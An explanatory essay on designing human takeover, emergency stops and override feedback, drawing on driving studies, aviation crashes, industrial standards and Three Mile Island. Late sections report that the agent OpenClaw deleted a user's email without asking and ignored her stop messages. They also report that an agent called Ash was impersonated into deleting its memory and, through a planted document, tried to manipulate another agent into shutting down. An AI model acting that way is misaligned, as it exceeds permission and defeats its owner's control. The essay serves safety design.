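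The valve can also jump when control goes back to the machine. Many controllers calculate the valve position by adding two terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, which is the gap between the set temperature and the measured one. The integral term adds up the error over time, which removes small errors that would otherwise persist. Suppose the integral term grows each second by 0.1 times the error, and the operator runs the tank by hand for 100 seconds at 2 degrees below the set temperature. If the controller keeps calculating during that time, its integral term grows by 20 points (0.1 × 2 × 100), even though its output isn't reaching the valve. When the operator switches back to automatic, the controller applies those 20 points to the valve all at once.

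Engineers call this integrator windup, and its effects continue after the jump. The integral term shrinks only when the tank is hotter than it should be. If the tank overshoots by 2 degrees, the controller takes another 100 seconds to remove the 20 points. Windup can also happen without a takeover, when the integral term keeps growing even though a valve is already fully open.

A valve won't jump when control passes between an automatic controller and an operator if the side not in control tracks the other's setting. While the controller is running the valve, the manual setting follows the controller's output. If that output is 60% when the operator takes over, the manual setting is also 60%, so the valve stays where it is. An ordinary dial can't follow the controller's output, so designers use a motor-driven dial or buttons that raise and lower the current value.

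While the operator is in charge, the controller keeps adjusting its integral term so that its calculated output matches the valve's actual position. Suppose the operator has set the valve to 35%, the error is still 2 degrees, and the proportional term is five times the error, or 10 points. The controller sets its integral term to 25, so that the two terms add up to 35. When the operator switches back to automatic control, the valve starts from 35% and opens by 0.2 points a second as the controller corrects the remaining error. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

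An operator may take over a valve smoothly without learning that the process has changed. If scale has been building up on the heating coil, the controller may have opened the valve from 40% to 60% over the past month to make up for it. The valve stays at 60% when the operator takes over, and nothing indicates that this position is unusual.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was defined as the time from the car's request, or from an event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. The 520 average times reported for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

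Much of that range comes from differences between the situations. The table shows how the average changed when researchers varied one condition within the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic around | 0.49 seconds longer |
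| Looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five experiments or fewer. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around seventy.

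Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. An earlier review, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, while those with seven took 3.04. This is probably because drivers with more time check their mirrors and adjust their position first, so a slow takeover can be a good one. A driver who jerks the wheel the wrong way after one second scores better on takeover time than one who looks around and brakes smoothly after four. Some of the experiments found responses that were fast but dangerous, with severe braking or steering.

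Designers also can't learn much from the average about the people most likely to crash. In one experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average to take control, with a standard deviation of 9.3. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed more than 38 seconds. In other experiments, some participants never responded, and the researchers left them out of the averages.

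Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. People may react more slowly in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. On the other hand, most experiments tested the same people more than once, and practice makes them faster. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. The results are much better evidence about what slows drivers down, and holding a phone clearly does.

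### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Any film on the car's own screens must stop. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not take over, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a standstill, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began.

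Ten seconds is well above the 2.72-second average, and one of the earlier reviews of takeover experiments also judged it adequate. But it is only about half the average in the experiment with the 60-second countdown. Those drivers knew they had a minute, so the comparison makes the regulation look a little less adequate than it is.

For an event known in advance, such as the car's exit, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching that point if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, this means at least 524 metres ahead. The car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds, then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre.

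An obstacle on the road may give much less warning. The regulation requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect what is ahead at a distance of at least 150 metres. At that speed, the car covers 150 metres in just over four seconds, so the driver can't have ten seconds to respond to something first detected at that distance. But a car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 130 metres, so it can stop in time by itself if it starts braking within about half a second. The regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding such collisions, even during a transition demand. This is the regulation's best feature, because nobody's safety depends on a distracted driver reacting in four seconds.

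The arrangement is weaker after a severe system failure. The car may then start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet the other requirements. The driver may have to take over with no grace period, while the car is having difficulty driving itself.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. It has to detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must give a warning, followed by a transition demand if the warning goes on for 15 seconds. In the slowest case, 55 seconds could pass between the last sign of an alert driver and the start of the manoeuvre (30 + 15 + 10), and the car has to drive safely throughout.

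Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car can't confirm in the same way that the driver understands the situation, since a driver may look straight at a closed lane without realising that the car is about to hit the barrier. The regulation also leaves the rules for drivers' behaviour to other bodies. It requires the car to stop a film on its own screen, but not one on a phone in the driver's hand, the distraction that impaired drivers so much in the experiments.

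UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving more generally and takes a different approach. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the regulation puts less weight on strict pass/fail tests than on measures such as a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) states that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. If the system relies on a person as a fallback, it must verify that the person is ready before it hands over control, according to AUTOCRYPT.

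A safety case allows a manufacturer to give a sleepy driver more time to take over than an alert one, which makes sense. But it is harder for a regulator to check than a ten-second minimum, which can be timed with a stopwatch, because it depends on evidence about drivers, and most of that evidence comes from simulators.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The plane crashed four minutes and 23 seconds later. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what happened in that time.

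One of the co-pilots announced almost at once that he had the controls, an excellent takeover by the measure that driving researchers use. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and none of the three pilots identified the stall. All 228 people on board died.

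The aircraft the co-pilots took over also handled differently than usual. Without reliable airspeed readings, its flight computers had switched to a backup mode. This removed the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, and it made the aircraft respond more sharply when the pilot flying tried to level the wings. He had to deal with this unfamiliar handling while he still needed to work out why the autopilot had disconnected.

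The stall warning made this harder. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The pilots could have held the nose and the engine power roughly where they were and waited. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never been trained, at high altitude, in the procedure for unreliable airspeed or in flying by hand. Their airline had given them a job that came up only when the automation failed, in conditions where they had always relied on it.

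### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took over only part of what the automation was doing. On 10 March 2019, their Boeing 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with a faulty sensor that indicated the nose was far too high. Software called MCAS responded by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could tilt it back with electric trim switches on their control columns, but MCAS would then push the nose down again.

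According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the first officer called for the cutout switches after MCAS had acted twice, as Boeing's procedure directed. The switches stopped MCAS's next command from moving the stabilizer, but they also cut power to the motor that the pilots' own trim switches used. To move the stabilizer, the pilots had only a hand wheel connected to it by cables.

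The wheel was too heavy to turn. The stabilizer was still tilted to push the nose down, and the pilots were pulling back hard on their columns to hold the nose up, which put a large load on the mechanism. The engines were still at nearly full take-off power, so the aircraft kept accelerating. Aerodynamic loads grow roughly with the square of the speed, so the load at 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, is about 1.85 times the load at 250 knots. Pilots can relieve the load by briefly easing off the column, but the nose then drops, and this aircraft was only a few thousand feet above the ground.

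The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working. The recorder shows that about a minute later the pilots made two brief electric trim commands, which moved the stabilizer slightly, so the crew must have switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagree about how much of this to blame on the crew. The BEA and the US National Transportation Safety Board argued that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the pilots had managed the engine power and the trim. Boeing had noted after an earlier MAX crash that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before they moved the cutout switches. This crew used the electric trim but cut it off before they had brought the stabilizer all the way back. As with a process valve, the setting at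 the moment of takeover mattered, and cutting off the trim left the stabilizer at a bad one.

Even so, a fallback that works only at moderate speed, and only after the crew has taken another step, is a poor one for people under this much pressure. Earlier 737s had a better design, because one of their two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both.

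### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 asks of AI systems

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification, applies similar ideas to AI in general. It defines the controller as the person or other system in control, and control points as the places where a controller can act on the system, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one party releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement). Engagement can include confirming that the new controller has control.

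If the automation disengages before the person takes over, nobody is in control for a while. If the person takes over first, the two may work against each other. Pilots avoid both problems by saying aloud who has the controls.

The specification also uses the term "span of control" for the set of control points that someone can use for a particular purpose. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water network, and an engineer takes over the pumps to deal with a burst main. If the AI still controls the valves, it may respond to the falling pressure by sending more water towards the leak. The engineer's span of control is too small for the job. On Ethiopian 302, the cutout switches removed a control point that the pilots still needed.

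ISO/IEC set two conditions for an AI system to be controllable. The system must show its state well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Air France 447 largely failed the first condition because the crew could not make sense of what the aircraft was showing them. The hand wheel on Ethiopian 302 failed the second condition.

Designers should also reduce the uncertainty on both sides of a transfer and consider the time and energy it takes. Ideally, the transfer happens within reasonable limits and with little interruption. The specification also covers testing. "Reasonable" is far vaguer than ten seconds because the document has to apply to everything from credit scoring to vehicles. A developer following it therefore has to work out the longest acceptable takeover time for the particular system and then measure actual takeover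 times.

The person taking over also needs knowledge that no interface can supply on the spot. *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019), by the safety engineer John McDermid, argues that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so, and that the knowledge should come from outside the system. For example, a judge who receives a recommended sentence from an AI system can consult case law, but someone whose only information comes from the system may end up clicking "OK" on whatever it proposes.

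### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to warn people earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and cars that share information, rather than new kinds of alarm. This helps with roadworks or bad weather, but not with a failure that comes without warning, as when the airspeed probes iced over. Earlier warnings are also less certain, and if most turn out to be unnecessary, people learn to ignore them.

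A system can also share control with a person for a while instead of handing it over all at once. UN Regulation 157 lets a car keep correcting the steering after the driver takes over, gradually reducing its support so that the driver can get used to steering again. It also lets the car weaken or block driver input that would cause an imminent collision. When control is shared, drivers may not know how much of the driving they must do. The regulation limits this risk by forbidding the car to switch automatically from lane keeping to another function that continuously steers or controls its speed. After such a switch, a driver could easily believe that the car was still driving itself.

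A partial takeover leaves the person with less to do than a full one. With the old cutout switch, the pilots of Ethiopian 302 could have disabled MCAS and kept their electric trim. But the person has to know which part has failed, which is often the hardest thing to find out in an emergency. The parts must also be able to work separately, which the pumps and valves in the water network could not do.

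Regular practice counters the loss of skill, which affects even experts. McDermid points out that skills fade when people rarely use them, and that highly automated driving could do this to drivers. In the driving experiments, people were one second faster at their second takeover, but it usually came soon after the first, so this is little evidence of what they would remember a year later. The BEA recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. Staff who use an AI system to help run a plant or a hospital could work a shift without it at regular intervals and record how long they take to get everything under control.

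Such exercises cost money and carry some risk, since staff may make mistakes the automation would have avoided. People also do better in a drill than in a real failure because they know something is about to go wrong. An organization that practises only the failures it has thought of may still be unprepared for others.

*AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, recommends testing people and AI together and providing a safe fallback state. If trained people in a realistic test can't take over in the time available, designers should stop relying on them in an emergency and build a machine that can reach a safe state by itself. This can be difficult. McDermid notes that a car may need to keep going for only a few tens of seconds to reach the side of the road, but a ship may have to run normally for several days to reach port.

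## Making an override easy to find and reach, and hard to misuse

A stop that leads to a well-chosen safe state is still useless if the person who needs it doesn't notice the button, can't reach it or lacks the password. Factory engineers have worked on this problem the longest, because the person who has to stop a machine may be a visitor who has never seen it before.

### What ISO 13850 requires of an emergency stop

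*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) is the international standard for emergency stops on machines. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, and it must override all other functions without impairing protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it.

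Resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine. Suppose a worker presses the button because a colleague's sleeve has caught in a conveyor, and someone who can't see the colleague then releases the button. Under the standard, the conveyor stays still until a person also gives a start command. ISO still warns against relying on the emergency stop to prevent an unexpected start, so a technician who has to reach into the machine should also lock off its power.

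An emergency stop button is red, with a yellow background where there is room for one. Machines normally have a button at each operator's station and anywhere else a risk assessment shows one is needed. ANSI, the American standards body, also permits other controls, including wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals. A rope along a conveyor lets people stop the conveyor from any point along its length. Designers can put a collar around a button so that a passing elbow won't press it, but a pedal must not have a cover that keeps people from reaching it.

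Each device also has a "span of control", meaning the part of the machinery it stops. If three machines stand in a row and each has its own red button, a person in a hurry may press the wrong one. A single button that stops all three may be safer, because an override is identifiable only if people can tell what it will act on.

The most demanding clause requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the effects of the stop. The designer has to consider those effects in advance, by choosing how hard the machine brakes, in what order its parts shut down and which parts keep their power. A magnetic chuck, for example, may have to stay on until the workpiece it holds stops spinning. The emergency shutdown button at Chernobyl would fail this requirement, and so would the fuel cut-off at Nantes, which the firefighters could have used safely only if they had known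 about the air brakes.

The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. This is sensible, because people assume they can safely press a red button before assessing the situation, and that assumption is dangerous on a system that can't safely stop.

### Missed stops and needless stops on escalators

Escalators have red stop buttons that anyone may press. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

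Two of the riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so indifference doesn't fully explain why they didn't use the control that would have helped most. They may not have noticed it, or may have assumed it was for staff. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. A spokesperson quoted in Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) said that the buttons are at the top and bottom of each escalator and that "any member of the public" may press them.

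On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. The rider ahead of her pressed the button, according to the local television station WHDH (2026), and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez says the escalator stopped after about two minutes. In June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge also stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by their loose clothing. Firefighters freed that person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

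Three cases can't establish that the campaign caused the difference. News coverage of the death probably taught many people about the buttons, and in July the woman fell right behind someone who could help. But a campaign costs little, and the gap between more than twenty minutes and two is large, though even two minutes is a long time for someone whose clothing is tightening around their neck.

Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalators' stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider, according to Perez, who cites a 1989 newspaper report.

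The fear of pranks was reasonable. London's transport byelaws forbid people to use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and offenders can be fined. But when anyone can press a button, it is hard to find out who did. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), Maryland's highest court would not presume that a department store was at fault when its escalator stopped suddenly and a rider fell, partly because anyone could have pressed the button.

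Hiding an override button is a poor way to stop pranks, because it hinders rescuers more than pranksters. A rescuer has perhaps a minute to find the button and has probably never used one before, while a prankster has plenty of time to look for it.

It is better to make needless stops less harmful. On an escalator moving at half a metre per second, a stop within 5 centimetres takes 0.2 seconds and slows riders at 2.5 metres per second squared, a hard jolt for someone who isn't holding the handrail. Spreading the stop over 30 centimetres takes 1.2 seconds and cuts the deceleration to about 0.4. Washington's glide stop for routine halts cuts it to about 0.08, but takes six seconds, during which the steps keep pulling at whatever they have caught. Adding one second to the stop therefore removes most of the jolt, while adding another five mostly delays help for a trapped person. If the emergency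 button stopped the escalator firmly but not instantly, an operator could put up large signs with less worry about pranks.

### Stops that people avoid because restarting is costly

People also hold back from pressing a stop button when they know that restarting will be slow and expensive. Suppose stopping a production line costs $20,000 in lost output, and the operator has noticed a vibration that might lead to a $1 million breakdown. On cost alone, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown is above 2% (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If the operator could instead pause the line for a minute at a cost of $200, pausing to look would be worthwhile if the chance were above 0.02%. Operators may demand much stronger evidence before a full stop, because their managers will see the lost output but may never learn that a breakdown was coming.

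Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people faced with this choice tend to let the process run or find an unofficial way around it. He proposes a third option, a temporary intervention after which the system takes over again. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself could pause it while small children walk past. More demanding interventions include steering by hand for a while or changing a threshold for a single case.

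Herrmann's best example is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway and cuts in close ahead, the assistant may brake hard for no good reason. Some drivers switch it off at such places, then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann would give drivers a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, then turns it back on and tells them so. At 80 km/h, a truck covers about 670 metres in a 30-second suspension, whereas a driver who forgets to switch the assistant back on may go hundreds of kilometres without it.

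When a person suspends a protection, it should resume automatically, because the main danger is that they will forget to turn it back on. When they halt a dangerous movement, ISO 13850 requires that it not restart by itself, since someone's hand may still be in the way. A car that pauses to let children pass can safely resume by itself only if it first checks that they have all gone by. A designer who adds a pause button to a machine with an emergency stop should make the two look different and place them apart, because someone in a panic may press the nearer one.

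Herrmann asks that everyone affected be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, that people be able to end it quickly and undo its effects, and that the system keep a record. If users repeatedly make the same correction, the organization should change the system's settings permanently. He also expects that many employees will reject an AI system's output only if their employer supports them in doing so. These proposals are plausible, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind and that no empirical studies support the list of requirements. The existing examples are small, such as the knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to a single cup.

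### Stopping an agent from a phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw on her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tried it on a small test inbox and told it to check with her before acting. Her real inbox was much bigger, so the software condensed the earlier conversation to handle the volume and lost her instruction. The agent then began deleting messages without asking.

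Yue sent messages from her phone ordering the agent to stop, but it carried on. She described having to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs on Security, 2026). The programmer Willison (2026) posted a screenshot of the agent issuing a command, labelled "Nuclear option", to bin everything before 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. The reports all rest on Yue's own posts, but they agree that she had a working connection to the agent and still could not stop it from her phone.

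OpenClaw did recognize certain phrases as stop commands. A release within days of the incident added "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and phrases in several other languages, and allowed exclamation marks after a stop phrase (OpenClaw, 2026). A phrase still has to make up the whole message, because a user who writes "stop the newsletters from reaching my inbox" is giving the agent a task and doesn't want it to halt. The developers faced the same trade-off as the escalator operators, since strict matching misses some real stops and loose matching causes needless ones. A button marked "Stop" avoids the problem because users don't have to guess the wording.

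By September, users could correct some models in the middle of a response, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). The same version lets some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This helps after a crash, but a task that a person stopped on purpose should stay stopped, as a machine does under ISO 13850, so the software needs to record why each task ended.

A stop would be more reliable if it bypassed the agent's conversation. Perez points out that an AI model only produces requests, which a separate, conventional program carries out. Whatever the model produces, someone can halt that program, close the account it uses or cut its connection. Yue's agent was working in Gmail, so she could probably have withdrawn its access to her account from her phone. But few people would think of that while watching their email disappear. A designer could provide one clearly labelled button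 in a separate app that withdraws the agent's access.

The backup route also has to be independent of whatever has failed. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and from each other. Engineers could not log in remotely because the separate network meant for such emergencies was down too. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them further. A good test of a remote stop is to try it when the agent is busy, when the chat app is down and when the user is away from the home network.

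### Strangers who can stop an agent, and owners who cannot

Yue's agent ignored its owner, while another agent obeyed a stranger. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent called Ash, whose owner, Chris, communicated with it on the chat platform Discord. A researcher playing an attacker asked Ash for other people's private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", but Ash noticed the trick because a Discord account's ID number stays the same when its display name changes.

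The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions from that channel, and it identified the writer mainly by name and tone. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the weakness exists but not how often an attack would work.

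Putting the owner's ID number in the agent's permanent instructions would help on Discord, but email and other services the agent handles may have no such number to check. Shapira and colleagues favour stronger proof of identity, such as a cryptographic key or a second form of authentication.

Requiring stronger proof of identity also locks out more of the people who should be able to use the override. The owner may have lost the phone that receives the login code, or the person on duty may be a colleague whose account nobody has set up. The child in Perez's example of the overheating oven needs a mechanical switch. A single check for every command will be too strict for some commands and too lax for others, so it makes more sense to match each command's check to the harm a stranger could do with it.

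| Command | What a stranger could do with it | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for a few minutes | Cause a short delay | None, for anyone who can see the agent at work |
| Stop until further notice | Take away the service | The owner or a named deputy, with a second way in if the login fails |
| Restart | Bring back the original danger | The owner or deputy, after finding out why it stopped |
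| Delete its memory or change who controls it | Do permanent damage | The owner, with a second proof of identity and a waiting period |

Ash let anyone it believed was Chris order a shutdown, a deletion or a change of administrator. If it had applied the checks in the table, the researcher might still have obtained a pause by using the false name, but Chris could have quickly undone it.

The table is written for agents that are safe to stop. If the agent is running a hospital's pumps, a pause can do serious harm, so the first row should require a stricter check or an immediate replacement for the agent. California's refinery rule, which separates recommending a shutdown from ordering one, is a good model for such systems.

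### The stop channel as a target

Attackers may also be able to exploit any route that lets an owner stop a system remotely. They might stop the system to disrupt whoever relies on it, or block the owner's stop command while the system does damage. The Triton malware showed that attackers will target safety controls.

Outsiders may also use an override channel to get further into the system. Krebs on Security reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control pages for the AI agent OpenClaw exposed to the internet. On a badly configured page, an outsider could read the passwords and keys that the agent used and change what the owner saw, so the owner might never realize that the agent needed stopping.

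Other agents can send false stop requests too. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document, then added an "Agents' Security Test Day" to it. Ash responded by emailing another agent to try to manipulate it into shutting down. An agent that accepts stop requests from other agents needs to check them at least as carefully as those from people.

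Designers can limit the damage by giving the stop channel its own key that can only stop the system. A thief who steals that key can interrupt the work but can't read the owner's email or give new orders. A separate key doesn't help if an attacker cuts the connection so that the stop command never arrives. Designers can make the system stop whenever it loses contact, but then anyone who cuts the connection can stop it. That risk is acceptable for a robot lawnmower but not for a ventilator keeping a patient alive at home, which needs a stop control that someone at the bedside can reach.

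## Showing what an override did, recording it and testing it

Most people who override a machine can't watch it respond. The valve is behind a wall or the software runs in a distant data centre, so they have to judge from a lamp or a message on a screen. They need to know whether the command went out, the machine received it, the action took place, and the hazard is gone. Any of the first three can happen without the next. A display that shows only that the command went out can be worse than no display, because it can lead people to believe the override worked and stop checking.

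### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply that normally carried away its heat. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

A lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators relied on this lamp and believed the valve was shut. The leak went on for more than two hours.

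BTW Media lists other signs, including a hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the reactor building, a filling sump and falling pressure. But the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. They also had many alarms to read. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators had learned in training to keep the water in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure, at a specified level. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut the emergency flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core, and about half the core melted. According to the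 President's Commission, the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Cutting back the pumps was itself an override, and it made sense if the valve was closed. The table shows which of the four facts the operators could see.

| Fact | What could have shown it | What the operators had |
|---|---|---|
| The command went out | A lamp wired to the control signal | This lamp |
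| The valve mechanism received it | A return signal from the mechanism | No separate display |
| The valve closed | A position switch on the valve, or a flow meter in the drain pipe | A hot pipe, which they were used to |
| The leak was over | Steady pressure and a gauge for the water around the core | Falling pressure, and no such gauge |

A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the operators there also had no direct indication of the valve's position and assumed it was closed. They also interfered with the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed a second valve behind the first after about twenty minutes. A near miss like this can reveal a misleading lamp before it contributes to an accident, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received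 the warning.

The best place to measure an effect is where it happens. A position switch on the valve would have shown that it was open, and a flow meter would have shown this even if the switch had jammed. Designers can have the system compare each command with its result. If the valve has not closed five seconds after the command, the display should show "commanded closed, still open". If the sensor fails, the display should show "position unknown" instead of the last good reading. These mismatches should have priority over routine messages, because adding a lamp for every fact would make the important ones harder to notice among the 52 alarms.

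### Passengers who get no answer

Pulling an alarm on a London Underground train between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes. The driver normally continues to the next platform, because a smoky tunnel is a bad place to stop. The passenger who pulled the alarm feels the train keep moving and may reasonably think the alarm is broken.

The alarm does stop a train that is still leaving a platform. This happened at Holland Park station on 25 August 2013, when smoke entered a departing train and passengers set off one alarm after another. The train stopped with some of its doors beside the platform, but the doors stayed shut for about four minutes. Thirteen people, including children, climbed out through the doors at the ends of the carriages, where they could have slipped onto the electrified track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because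 nobody told the passengers what was happening.

The alarm had alerted the driver and the train had stopped, but passengers in the carriage saw smoke and heard no response. A recorded message such as "The driver has your alarm. Stay on the train; the doors will open at the platform" would have cost little and could play without waiting for a busy driver. It should play only after the alarm has registered in the cab, or it would repeat the mistake of the lamp at Three Mile Island.

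An acknowledgement matters most when the system delays its response on purpose. If a chemical plant takes twenty minutes to wind down, for most of that time it looks as if the command didn't work. An impatient operator may then cut the power, stopping the cooling that the shutdown depends on. If the system shows the current step and how long it should take, people can see why they should wait and notice when the sequence has stalled.

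### What a record of an override has to hold

After the emergency, somebody has to work out whether the override was right and what to change. To do this, they need a record of the system's state before and after the override, who acted, what information that person had, which software version was running, and what people restored afterwards.

The "after" part of the record has to continue beyond the moment of the stop. At Nantes, a log that ended when the engine stopped would have shown a successful shutdown and missed the important readings, which came during the following hour. Many overrides cut the power to everything else, so a recorder needs its own power supply.

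Recording what people did is easier than recording what they knew. The flight recorder on Air France 447 stored the airspeed displayed on the captain's side but not on the right, where the co-pilot who was flying sat, so investigators could not establish exactly what he had seen. For an AI system, the record should include the screen or summary the person was shown at the time, because a summary produced later may include facts that arrived after the decision.

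The software version matters because online AI models change often. If an operator rejects a model's advice in March and an investigator enters the same question in June, the answer may come from a different model.

Current logs of AI agents often lack such basics. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an attempt to replay existing logs through a program that checks whether agents followed the rules. The logs rarely included a person's approval and never included the time. In another collection of failures, the best of three methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

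The state an operator restores also needs checking. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of openly available models, in which an agent abandoned part of a task and the surrounding software rolled that part back. In 25 of 63 cases, data left in the model server's temporary memory still changed a later decision, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. A record that read only "rolled back" would have been misleading in those cases.

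The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organizations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies the minimum that logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list.

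UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, is much more specific. It requires a recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, with the date and a time accurate to one second. The table compares these rules with the record that Shah and Kathrotia propose for software agents.

| Item | EU AI Act | UN Regulation 157 | Shah and Kathrotia |
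|---|---|---|---|
| State before and after | Events relevant to risk, which the provider has to work out | The type of event, but not the surrounding traffic | Fingerprints of the content before and after each step |
| Who acted | Named people only for biometric matches | Whether the driver steered, braked, accelerated or used a switch | The person or program that acted, and any approval |
| Information they had | The input and the database, only for biometric matches | The reason for a takeover request | The content supplied, with its source |
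| Version running | No specific requirement | The software version | Fingerprints of the rule files and tool descriptions |
| What was restored | No specific requirement | When the system next switched on | Identifiers for the saved files, conversation and memory |

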